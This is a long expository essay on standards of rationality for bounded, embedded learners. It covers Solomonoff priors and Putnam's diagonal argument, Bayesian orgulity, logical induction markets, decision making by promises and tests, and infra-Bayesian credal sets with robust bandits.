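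Such sequences need not be contrived. For Laplace's rule, the construction can produce the strictly alternating flips of the earlier example, which is an easy pattern to notice. After one head the rule favors heads, so the next flip is a tail. The forecast is now even, and if the construction breaks ties with a head, the cycle starts again. A more sophisticated learner would fail on more complicated sequences, and might never encounter them unless something in its environment could predict its forecasts.

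Neth uses Putnam's argument to challenge a common defense of the Solomonoff prior. The prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine, or programming language. In most languages, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros followed by ones, but someone could design a language in which the reverse is true. After seeing ten zeros, learners using the two languages may make opposite forecasts. The usual reply is that their forecasts will eventually converge, because each machine can run the other's programs with an interpreter of fixed length, so neither prior assigns zero probability to anything to which the other assigns positive probability.

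A separate complaint is that nobody can compute any of these priors. The usual reply is that people can use computable approximations, but Neth argues that this reply conflicts with the earlier appeal to eventual agreement. Every computable approximation gives probability zero to its own diagonal sequence, while another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. Absolute continuity between the two can then fail, and with it the guarantee that they will come to agree. By a theorem of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, a learner without that guarantee must even give some positive probability to polarization, in which shared evidence drives the two toward the greatest possible disagreement. Requiring all approximations to rule out the same events would restore agreement, but they would then all rule out some computable worlds, and the prior was meant to cover every computable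 world.

A defender could say that the agent's real probabilities are incomputable and that the approximations are only tools for reporting them. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have incomputable probabilities. This doubt seems justified for an embedded agent, because its actions come from the calculation it actually performs. Subjective Bayesians can accept all this, since they never claimed that a prior was free of substantive assumptions.

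The speed prior, introduced by Jürgen Schmidhuber, avoids part of the difficulty because it is computable. It gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. Leike reports that a version of it forecasts the next observation accurately, except in a vanishing fraction of rounds, whenever a program can estimate the true probabilities in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. Putnam's construction shows that the speed prior cannot itself run in polynomial time. If it did, so would its diagonal sequence, and the learner would have to predict a sequence built to defeat it. The learner must therefore use more computing time than the worlds it can learn, which is the opposite of an embedded agent's situation.

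### Whether certainty of success is a fault

A learner's own probabilities give it no reason to suspect that its hypotheses exclude the truth. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), considers this a defect in the Bayesian account of rationality. A Bayesian agent is certain that, on any question an endless stream of data would settle, its confidence in the right answer will approach 100%. Even an agent unshakably certain from the start that a coin lands heads one time in three is certain of reaching the truth about the coin's bias.

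How much a wide prior helps an agent find the truth depends on the problem. If a process has finitely many possible outcomes with fixed chances, as a die does, then an agent whose prior gives some probability to every neighborhood of every hypothesis will find the true chances, whatever they are. Belot notes that if the process has infinitely many possible outcomes, then for typical priors and typical hypotheses about the chances, the agent is all but guaranteed not to find the truth. "Typical" has the same topological sense here as in Belot's theorem on calibration.

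In Belot's example, an agent sees the binary digits of a number one at a time and has to decide whether the number is rational, which means that the digits eventually repeat. Suppose the agent is open-minded, so that whatever it has seen, some further digits would make it think the number is probably rational and others would make it think the number is probably irrational. An opponent who chooses the digits can push the agent's confidence that the number is rational above one half, then below, then above again, without end. Belot proves that an open-minded agent fails on typical sequences, yet the agent gives this failure a probability of zero.

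Several philosophers have taken Belot to mean that a rational agent must not give probability one to a topologically negligible set. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, explain that this rule would be absurd because it would forbid anyone to believe that a coin is fair, since the sequences in which heads come up half the time in the long run form a negligible set. They attribute this reading of Belot to Simon Huttegger, among others, and think Belot needs only the weaker premise that some doubt about one's eventual success should be permissible.

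Nielsen and Stewart compare the dispute to an argument by the statistician Bruno de Finetti about a lottery with one ticket for every whole number. Such a lottery seems like it could be fair, but standard probability theory doesn't allow it. The tickets' chances must add up to one, but they add up to infinity if every ticket has the same positive chance, and to zero if every ticket has a chance of zero. De Finetti's solution was to drop countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their separate probabilities. Adam Elga also dropped it in his reply to Belot, and found a probability assignment that gives typical failure a positive chance. Critics objected that Elga's agent was modest about only one hypothesis, and Nielsen and Stewart extended his construction to answer this objection.

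Dropping countable additivity makes room for modesty, but it puts the convergence theorem at risk. Pomatto and colleagues show that without countable additivity, agents with compatible opinions may disagree forever, however much evidence they share. They also consider a tester who wants to catch ignorant experts without failing honest, informed ones. If experts may announce any opinion that satisfies the looser rules, an ignorant expert can defeat every such test by choosing an announcement at random in the right way. If experts may announce only opinions that obey the merging theorem, the tester can design a test that ignorant experts may fail. A Bayesian who follows Elga may therefore have to give up some of what made convergence attractive.

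The Blackwell-Dubins theorem guarantees convergence with probability one but doesn't identify the exceptional sequences. *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2026) addresses this question using Martin-Löf randomness. A sequence is random in this sense if it passes every one of a broad family of computable tests for patterns that the true distribution makes improbable. The paper characterizes these sequences by weak merging. Along them, the forecasts of suitably compatible computable learners approach the true chances of the next observation, and the KL divergences between the two have a finite sum. Compatibility here is stricter than absolute continuity and requires the learner's expected extra log loss to stay below some finite limit. The paper also proves a similar result for Schnorr randomness, which uses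 a more restricted family of tests.

This answers part of Belot's charge. If the learner is compatible with the process that generates its data, it can fail in this way only on sequences that a computable test would identify as unlike that process's output. For a fair coin, the topologically typical sequences fail such a test because heads don't come up half the time in the long run. But an incompatible learner has no such guarantee, and it is just as sure that it will succeed.

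### Whether data can show that the truth is included

A learner's confidence doesn't show whether its hypotheses include the truth, so it would need to find out from its observations. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) proves that for some hypothesis classes, no method can determine this from a finite sample.

The proof works for a class with a single hypothesis. For example, a doctor might believe that a drug has an even chance of working for any patient, whatever the patient's genetic profile. In one possible world the doctor is right. In another, the profile completely determines whether the drug works, but with no pattern, as if someone had tossed a coin once for each profile and recorded the result. The doctor's forecast is then off by 50 percentage points for every patient. As long as no two patients have the same profile, the results look like coin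 tosses in both worlds. With 1,000 patients and a trillion equally likely profiles, the chance of any repeat is about one in two million, so no statistical test could tell the worlds apart noticeably better than guessing. A few million patients would probably include some repeats, but for any sample size, enough possible profiles would make the two worlds practically indistinguishable.

The argument fails if the doctor can restore a patient to exactly the same condition and give the drug again, because different results would show that chance was involved. Jiang thinks this kind of reset is probably possible only in simulations. An embedded agent can't return the world, including itself, to an earlier state.

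Jiang also shows that whether a class contains the truth can depend on where we draw the line between the agent and its environment. Suppose the clinic's software deletes the profiles before the doctor sees the records. The doctor makes the same forecasts whether we count the software as part of the environment or as part of the doctor's own reasoning. If it is part of the environment, an even chance is the correct forecast given everything the environment provides, and the doctor's class contains the truth. If it is part of the doctor's reasoning, the class may not contain the truth.

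Jiang therefore replaces realizability with conditions on averages over the data. These conditions don't depend on where the line falls, and they can in principle be checked by sampling, although checking them for every function in a large class would take a lot of computation. The resulting guarantee compares the learner with the best that its own class of functions can support. In the clinic, the doctor can confirm that the drug works for about half of all patients, which is true in both worlds, but can't confirm that its effect on any particular patient is a matter of chance.

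## The case for beliefs that bounded traders cannot exploit

A learner usually can't find out whether the truth is among its hypotheses, and a third standard doesn't depend on the answer. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices at which anyone may bet, and requires that nobody with limited computing power can make unlimited money from those bets at limited risk.

### Why the usual betting argument asks too much

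This standard adapts an argument for the laws of probability that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed between the world wars. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bookie can sell this person both tickets for $1.20 and will owe only $1 whether or not it rains. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a "Dutch book." People avoid Dutch books if their betting prices obey the laws of probability.

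But the laws of probability also apply to mathematics. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, because a mathematical truth follows from anything, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use this example in *Logical Induction* and trace the problem to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Most people would price the claim about the digit at 10 cents, and a bookie who had computed the digit would have a sure profit. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted that the bookie only has to know one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Avoiding every Dutch book therefore requires logical omniscience, or knowing everything that follows from what one knows.

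Other philosophers had suggested that the rule about implication should apply only once the reasoner has proved the implication, which leaves open what the probabilities should be before then. Garrabrant and colleagues instead limit the computing power of the bookies.

### How logical induction works

In their system, every mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every sentence and must buy or sell shares at that price. The price of a sentence $\varphi$ on day $n$, written $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$, is also the reasoner's probability for it. A slow deductive process publishes theorems over time. On day $n$ it might publish every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. A good reasoner would set sensible prices long before the proofs arrive.

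The traders are programs that write out buy and sell orders each day. A trader's computing time on day $n$ must stay below some fixed polynomial in $n$, so it can run for longer on later days. Its orders may depend on the day's prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can't turn a large purchase into a sale.

Most of the shares a trader holds will be unsettled, so their value is uncertain. To deal with this, we consider every way of marking sentences true or false that is consistent, by the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not", with the theorems published so far. Each such marking $W$ gives the trader a plausible net worth. If $T_i$ stands for the trades of day $i$, including the cash paid or received, and $D_n$ for the theorems published by day $n$, the trader exploits the reasoner when the set

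$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \geq 1,\; W \text{ consistent with } D_n \Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the sentence is proved on day 10. Just before the proof, the trader has spent $4.50 on nine shares and could lose all of it, since nothing proved so far rules out that the shares are worthless. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. By contrast, a trader whose stakes grow tenfold after every win doesn't exploit the reasoner even if it always wins, because the amount it might lose has no limit.

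A trader can also profit from sentences that will never have a proof. If "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B has a proof, a trader who pays 20 cents for a share of A and 30 cents for a share of B is certain to hold at least $1 worth of shares.

### Building the market

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists by constructing one. Their algorithm lists every possible trader by pairing each program with every polynomial time limit. A program that overruns its limit makes no trade that day. The algorithm then combines the traders into a single firm, adding one more each day. The firm runs the $k$th trader with every whole-dollar budget $b$, scales back any trade that could lose more than the budget, and multiplies what remains by $2^{-k-b}$.

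With these weights, the firm's members can never lose more than $2 in total. If some trader could exploit the prices, its scaled-down copy would win without limit while the others lost at most $2. The firm would then exploit the prices too, so the algorithm only has to find prices that the firm can't exploit.

It looks for a fixed point, a set of prices that a certain rule leaves unchanged. The rule adds to each share's price the number of shares the firm would buy at that price, or subtracts the number it would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and $1. For example, if the firm would buy $0.3 - p$ shares at a price of $p$, the fixed point is 30 cents, where the firm doesn't trade. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind has a fixed point, which is why the traders' orders must be continuous. At the fixed point the firm buys only at $1 and sells only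 at zero, so it can't profit.

A computer can only approximate the fixed point, but it can get close enough that the firm gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$. The firm's total gain then never reaches $1, and no trader in it can exploit the prices.

### Why a claim about a distant digit costs ten cents

Most proofs about logical inductors describe a trader that would profit if the reasoner lacked some good property. Suppose a series of claims states that certain digits of π are 7s, with the digits so far out that the deductive process settles each claim long after its turn in the series. Suppose also that no efficient method can pick out a group of these claims in which the share of 7s differs from one in ten. This seems to be true of π, though nobody has proved it.

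Now suppose that the price of the $n$th claim on day $n$ is always 7 cents. A trader buys one share, waits until the deductive process settles it, and then buys another. After 1,000 settled shares, it has spent $70 and collected about $100. It used an efficient method to choose what to buy, so by assumption the fraction of 7s among its purchases approaches one in ten. An unlucky start can therefore cost it only a limited amount, and it never has more than 7 cents at stake in unsettled shares. Because its losses are limited while its gains keep growing, it exploits the reasoner.

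A logical inductor's prices therefore can't keep falling to 7 cents, or to any other fixed level below 10 cents. A trader who sells overpriced claims rules out levels above 10 cents in the same way, so the price of the $n$th claim on day $n$ approaches 10 cents. Both traders have to phase in their orders gradually to satisfy the continuity rule. Once the deductive process reaches the digit, the price of that claim moves to zero or $1.

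The trader doesn't need a theory of π, or even a forecast for any particular digit. This makes the standard stricter in one way than a cap on regret against a few hypotheses. The learner that swung between 0.6 and 0.4 as the chance of heads for a fair coin never did more than one bit worse than its better hypothesis. But a trader who sold it shares in heads at nearly 60 cents, and bought shares from it at just over 40, would gain almost 10 cents a flip on average.

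### Which of the guarantees concern truth

A logical inductor's price for each sentence converges, because a trader could otherwise buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with a price of $1 for every theorem and $0 for every sentence the axioms refute. This property, called limit coherence, is a guarantee about truth if the axioms are true. The guarantee doesn't extend to truths the axioms can't prove, because any sentence they neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between $0 and $1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the consistency of arithmetic is such a sentence, if arithmetic is consistent. The reasoner never becomes certain of it, but it learns to expect any particular search for a contradiction to fail.

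The reasoner can also recognize theorems before they are proved. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, however hard they are to prove, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ approaches $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might start trusting Srinivasa Ramanujan's next unproved formula after checking enough of the earlier ones.

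Calibration concerns truth too, but only as far as bounded traders can check it. If the reasoner gives about 80% to infinitely many claims in an efficiently listed series, and the fraction of them that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. But the fraction may never converge. Suppose the claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the claims in each block are all true if some distant digit of π is even and all false if it is odd. A reasoner that can't compute the digits should give each claim 50%, and a logical inductor learns to do so if the digits are hard enough to predict. Yet after a long block of true claims, nearly all the claims so far will have been true. The calibration theorem guarantees only that the average error keeps returning close to zero, which seems to be as much as anyone could ask here.

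Self-trust guarantees, roughly, that if the reasoner supposes it will later give a sentence a probability above 95%, it now gives the sentence at least about 95% on that supposition. More care is needed with sentences about the reasoner's own prices, such as one that is true if its own price on day $n$ is below 80 cents. Traders buy at any lower price, because the sentence is then true, and sell at 80 cents or above, because it is then false. A logical inductor's price for such sentences approaches 80 cents and ends up so close that bounded traders can't predict which side it will fall on. Anyone who knew the exact price would know whether the sentence was true, so the self-trust theorem assumes that the reasoner knows its later price only approximately.

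A logical inductor's prices can change without any new observation, because the reasoner has had longer to think, and Bayes' rule doesn't cover such changes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had argued for other reasons that learning need not mean becoming certain of a proposition and then applying Bayes' rule. Someone who glimpses a cloth by candlelight may grow more confident that it is green without becoming certain of anything. Jeffrey called this view radical probabilism, and Abram Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* (2020) connects it with logical induction.

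If Bayes' rule is optional, something else has to distinguish learning from arbitrary changes of mind. For a logical inductor, part of the difference is that the changes aren't predictable. Its price for a sentence comes to match its own expectation of the later price, because a trader who could tell the price would be higher next month would buy today.

The last guarantee compares the reasoner's limiting probabilities with the universal semimeasure, the formal version of the Solomonoff prior. Suppose the language contains symbols $b_1, b_2, \ldots$ that the axioms don't mention, so that they can stand for observations. The limiting probability of any finite string of these bits is then at least some fixed fraction of its probability under the universal semimeasure. If the fraction is 1/1,000, the total log loss of the limiting forecasts exceeds that of Solomonoff's by at most about 10 bits.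 Putnam's argument doesn't rule this out, because the limiting probabilities are incomputable and the reasoner only ever has approximations to them.

### Promises and tests

An agent that has prices still needs a rule for choosing actions. It could choose the action with the highest expected reward at a logical inductor's prices, but it would then need prices for claims about what would happen if it took actions it won't take, and no observation will settle those claims. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) report that this approach fails for related reasons, and propose a standard for decisions that avoids claims about actions not taken.

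Their agent makes a series of choices and learns only the reward, from 0 to 1, of each option it takes. Before each choice, it estimates the reward it will get. It also has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward.

The agent must meet two conditions. The first is that it doesn't overestimate. If $e_t$ is its estimate in round $t$ and $r_t$ the reward, then

$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (e_t - r_t) \;\leq\; 0$$

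The second condition, coverage, concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. If a hypothesis does this only finitely often, the agent can ignore it. Otherwise the agent must have a test set for it, a set of rounds $M$ in which the agent took the option that the hypothesis recommended. The hypothesis's record is its total reward in those rounds minus its total promises,

$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \leq T} (r_t - h_t)$$

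where $h_t$ is the promise in round $t$. Over the rounds in which the hypothesis outbids the agent's estimate, this record must fall toward minus infinity. The agent may therefore keep turning down attractive promises only if the hypothesis that makes them keeps breaking them when tested.

An auction can produce such an agent. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, for example $1/(n i^2)$ in round $n$ for the $i$th hypothesis. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so even a discredited one can eventually afford another test.

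But the tests become rare. Suppose the first hypothesis always promises 1 and delivers nothing, while the second promises 1/2 and delivers it. In the first million rounds, the agent follows the first hypothesis fewer than 30 times. The allowances for all the hypotheses total about 24 over the same period. The agent's total overestimate can't exceed that total, so it averages at most about 0.000024 per round.

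### A distant digit or a sure payment

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the two conditions with a repeated choice. In round $t$, one option pays the $2^t$-th binary digit of π, and the other pays a known amount $x_t$. Ordinary decision theory only advises the agent to compute the digit and then choose, which soon becomes impossible to do in time. If the digits are unpredictable, it seems sensible to take the sure payment when $x_t$ is more than 1/2 and the digit when it is less.

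The first condition alone doesn't lead to this behavior. An agent that always took the digit and alternated between estimates of 0 and 1 would not overestimate. Suppose we add a hypothesis that always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly $x_t$. The payment always matches the promise, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero on any test set. Coverage then requires the agent's estimates to be at least $x_t$ in all but finitely many rounds.

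We next add a hypothesis that always recommends the digit and promises 0.49, slightly less than 1/2. If the agent can't predict the digits, its choice of when to test this hypothesis is unrelated to their values. The tests therefore yield an average reward of 1/2, the hypothesis's record rises, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.49. Adding hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on raises this lower bound toward 1/2.

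The agent must now estimate at least the larger of $x_t$ and 1/2, and because it doesn't overestimate, it must also earn that much on average. If the sure payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent has to average 0.55. It would average 0.45 by always taking the sure payment and 0.5 by always taking the digit. To reach 0.55, it must take the digit when the sure payment is 0.3 and the sure payment when it is 0.6, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

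### When the reward depends on the choice

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, one option pays 1/2 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses the first option, and pays nothing otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact and always made the best choice would contradict itself. If it knew it would take the sure 1/2, it would know that the other option paid 1 and take that instead. If it knew it would take the other option, it would know that this option paid nothing and take the sure 1/2 instead.

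A deterministic agent can't have low regret here either, if regret means the shortfall against the better option in each round. If it takes the sure 1/2, the other option would have paid 1, and if it takes the other option, it gets nothing when it could have had 1/2. Either way, its regret is 1/2 in every round.

An agent that meets the two conditions still learns to behave sensibly. One hypothesis recommends the sure option and promises a reward of 1/2, which that option always yields. The agent must therefore estimate at least 1/2 in all but finitely many rounds and average a reward of 1/2, which it can do only by taking the sure option almost always. If a hypothesis recommends the other option and promises 1, its record falls by 1 every time the agent tests it.

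An agent that can toss a coin its environment can't predict could bring its average regret to zero. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this but deny that low regret is always desirable. They describe a case in which the agent takes the first of two options with probability $p$. The first option gives a reward of $1/4 + p/2$, and the second gives $p/4$ more. An agent certain to take the first gets 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4, because the second would have given 1. An agent certain to take the second has no regret but gets only 1/4, the lowest expected reward possible in this case.

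### How much the limits matter

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of logical induction, lists several drawbacks of the algorithm. It uses resources inefficiently, it doesn't decide what to think about, and its good properties either hold only in the limit or have poor bounds on how long they take to appear.

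The last drawback is the most serious for an agent with a finite life. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, it is still a logical inductor, because changing prices on finitely many days never affects whether it qualifies as one. The decision standard likewise allows any behavior for the first billion rounds.

The constructions do better than the standards in this respect. Since the firm of traders never gains $1 and its other members never lose more than $2, the $k$th trader with a budget of $b$ dollars can never win more than $3 \times 2^{k+b}$ dollars. For the 20th trader with a budget of $1, the limit is about $6.3 million, which it would reach by doubling its dollar 23 times. This limit resembles the one on how much a Bayesian learner can lose to a hypothesis with a low prior. But the trader may have to wait a very long time between doublings, because its money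 is tied up until the deductive process settles its shares.

No program can compute in general how long the wait will be. Suppose one could compute, for any theorem and any level below $1, a day after which the theorem's price would stay above that level. We could then find out whether a sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof while watching for a price too low for a theorem at that date. The limiting price of a sentence that isn't a theorem is less than $1, so one search or the other would always succeed. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic.

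Deciding what to think about is a large part of an embedded agent's problem. An engineer with an hour to judge whether a bridge is safe needs to know which calculations to do first. A logical inductor can assign a probability to every sentence about the bridge and still not help the engineer choose where to start.

The reasoner also needs more running time than the hypotheses it is judged against. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, no agent can cover every hypothesis that runs within a given time limit and also run within that limit itself. Otherwise, one hypothesis could run the agent's program, recommend an option the agent is about to reject, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow this hypothesis and so could never test it. The agent's running time only has to grow slightly faster than the limit, but the agent has no guarantee relative to hypotheses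 that need more time than it has.

A small reasoner still depends on a class under either standard, but the standards change what the members of the class have to do. A Bayesian hypothesis has to assign a probability to everything the learner observes, while a trader can correct one kind of mistake and otherwise stay out of the market. This seems to be an advantage for a reasoner with no true model of its world, because people can often tell that a forecast is too high without having a better theory of what causes the outcome.

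For an agent that acts, the standard of promises and tests is also myopic, since it counts only the current round's reward. If an option gives a reward of 0.6 now but limits every later reward to at most 0.1, a hypothesis that recommends it with a promise of 0.6 still meets that promise. The standard also requires the agent to keep testing any hypothesis that continues to promise more than the agent expects, which is dangerous if a single test can do permanent harm.

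## The case for hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, is a theory of agents that act. Much like the traders in a logical inductor's market, an agent's hypotheses don't have to cover the whole world. Each hypothesis specifies some regularities and leaves everything else open. The agent then chooses the action with the best expected result in the worst case that the hypothesis allows.

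### Leaving part of the world open

Kosoy explained the idea on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, using a world made of an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis might be that every odd-numbered bit is zero. A Bayesian version would also need probabilities for the even-numbered bits. The infra-Bayesian version is a credal set that contains every distribution on which the odd bits are certain to be zero. The hypothesis remains true whatever pattern the even bits follow, including one that no program could compute.

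Filan asked why the agent shouldn't average over the set. Kosoy replied that any average the agent can work with is a single distribution, which makes definite forecasts about the even bits. For example, an agent that treated these bits as fair coin tosses would be almost certain that about half will be ones. Averaging would therefore bring back the dogmatic belief that the whole world is easy to compute.

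An infra-Bayesian agent instead values an action by its expected reward under the least favorable distribution in the set. It can still have a prior over several hypotheses. If hypothesis $i$ has weight $w_i$ and credal set $C_i$, the value of action $a$ is

$$V(a) = \sum_i w_i \min_{P \in C_i} \mathbb{E}_P[r(a)]$$

where $r(a)$ is the reward. If every set contains just one distribution, this is ordinary expected reward.

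Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrates the rule with a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. For either urn, people usually value a $100 bet on red the same as a $100 bet on black, but they value both bets less for the second urn. No prior produces this pattern, because a Bayesian's values for the two bets on an urn always add up to $100. If an agent's credal set allows the chance of drawing red from the second urn to be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the agent values each bet on that urn at $40 and each bet on the first urn at $50. An agent sometimes has good reason to be wary in this way, though the example doesn't show that people are right to be wary of the second urn.

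### A bet against someone who picks the question

Gelb describes such a case in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. Omega, a predictor, has two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance that the true answer is yes. It asks Bob one of them, and he can refuse to answer. If he answers, he gains $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. Omega is good at predicting both the true answers and Bob's.

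Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his answer has no effect on the facts. Whatever probabilities he has for the answers and for Omega's choice, either "yes" or "no" has at least an even chance of being right, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents and always bets. But if there is a question he would get wrong, Omega asks him that one. He would get both right only a quarter of the time, so his average result is

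$$\tfrac14 \times 1.10 - \tfrac34 \times 1 = -0.475$$

Refusing would give him zero. Gelb contrasts him with Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian whose hypothesis specifies the probabilities of the answers but not which question Omega will ask. However she plans to answer, her credal set contains a distribution in which Omega asks the question she will get wrong. Every plan to bet has a negative value, so she refuses.

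The example has to assume that Omega can predict an answer even when it is chosen by coin toss. Otherwise, Bob could toss a coin, be right half the time whatever Omega asked, and gain 5 cents a round on average. Ingrid would then bet by coin toss too. Kosoy notes that with credal sets, a random choice can have a better worst case than any fixed one.

Even then, an agent doesn't need partial hypotheses to learn to stop. Exp3, a standard algorithm for this kind of problem, gives each option an exponential weight, as in prediction with expert advice, and picks options at random in proportion to their weights. Its regret against the best single option grows only as the square root of the number of rounds. If the options are the various ways of answering plus refusing, which always pays zero, then Exp3's average loss must shrink toward zero. Against this Omega, that requires refusing in nearly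 every round. If Omega turned out to be picking questions at random, betting would pay and Exp3 would learn to bet, while an Ingrid with only the one hypothesis would go on refusing.

Ingrid has the advantage of refusing from the first round, while the learner has to lose money first. This matters more when there are many options, because Exp3's regret also grows as the square root of their number. If Omega demanded answers to 20 questions at once, there would be over a million ways to answer, and the guarantee would be empty for roughly the first million rounds. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) calls the situation hopeless for large finite classes, and infinite ones generally have no such guarantee. A hypothesis that connects the options can help, because the result of one then tells the learner something about the others.

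### Competing with a guarantee

To study learning of this kind, Kosoy defined what are now called robust bandits. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees only the result of the arm it chose. In a robust bandit, each hypothesis $h$ gives every arm $x$ a credal set $h(x)$, and one hypothesis, $h^*$, is true. In each round the learner picks an arm $x_t$, an adversary picks any distribution from $h^*(x_t)$, and the learner sees an outcome $y_t$ drawn from that distribution. The reward $r(x_t, y_t)$ is a known function of the arm and the outcome.

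The learner's comparator is someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do. The most that this person can guarantee per round is

$$V^* = \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[r(x,y)]$$

and the learner's regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\Big]$$

Suppose the first of two arms pays $1 with a chance between 30% and 70%, and the second with a chance between 40% and 80%. The chances may change every round. The second arm guarantees an average of 40 cents a round and the first only 30, so $V^*$ is 40 cents. Suppose that for 1,000 rounds the chances are 70% for the first arm and 40% for the second. A learner that always picks the second arm earns about $400 and has no regret relative to $V^*$. But always picking the first arm would have earned about $700, so the learner's regret is about $300 by the usual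 standard for adversarial problems, which compares the learner with the best single arm in hindsight.

Kosoy says the new standard is weaker than the usual one. When there are only a few arms, the usual standard implies the new one, because the best arm in hindsight yields at least as much reward as the best guarantee.

The weaker standard is more useful when the usual one is unattainable. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point to problems with several steps per episode in which the lower bound on regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose an opponent works like a combination lock, paying $1 if the agent enters the correct sequence of 20 left and right presses and nothing otherwise. Someone who knew the sequence would win every episode, but the learner has to search about a million possibilities.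 If the true hypothesis also allows the opponent never to pay, $V^*$ is zero and the learner incurs no regret while searching.

Kosoy works out a simplified version of a more practical case, the control of a city's traffic lights. On any day, residents of one neighborhood may drive to the beach on one road or to the cinema on another. Their expected total number of trips is stable, but the split between the roads depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights. Drivers might all switch roads when a red light becomes a few seconds longer, so the controller can't assume that small changes have small effects. Each hypothesis therefore fixes the expected total and leaves the split open. In the worst case, everyone takes the road with the longer wait, so the controller has a reason to keep the two waits about equal.

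### Keeping to a plan after new evidence

Kosoy explained on AXRP that an agent reasoning from worst cases can abandon its own best plan if it updates in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in its credal set.

Suppose a farmer knows that a wet year and a dry year are equally likely. She has no probability for whether the border will be open to trade, and won't find out until harvest. In a wet year she will grow wheat for export. In a dry year she can either grow fodder, which sells only if the border is closed to cheap imports, or take a job.

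| | Border open | Border closed |
|---|---|---|
| Wet year, wheat | $10,000 | $0 |
| Dry year, fodder | $0 | $6,000 |
| Dry year, job | $4,000 | $4,000 |

If she plans to grow fodder in a dry year, she expects $5,000 with the border open and $3,000 with it closed. If she plans to take the job, she expects $7,000 with it open and $2,000 with it closed. The fodder plan has the better worst case, because fodder makes up for the lost wheat sales if the border closes. But if the year turns out dry and she then considers only dry years, fodder might earn nothing while the job is sure to pay $4,000, so she takes the job and follows the plan she had rejected.

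The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping a record of what the plan would have earned in the circumstances that didn't occur. Each distribution $\mu$ comes with a scale $\lambda$, which starts at 1, and an offset $b$, which starts at zero. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the change after an observation $L$ as

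$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mu((1-L)\,g)\big)$$

Here $\mu L$ is the part of the distribution that is consistent with the observation, and $\mu((1-L)g)$ is the expected reward from the part that the observation ruled out. When the farmer learns that the year is dry, each possibility keeps half its weight. The open border gets an offset of $5,000, for the wheat she would have sold in a wet year, and the closed border gets zero. Fodder is then worth $5,000 if the border is open and $3,000 if it is closed, while the job is worth $7,000 or $2,000. These are the same figures as before, so she keeps to her plan. A final step rescales the values without changing how the actions rank. If there is only one distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

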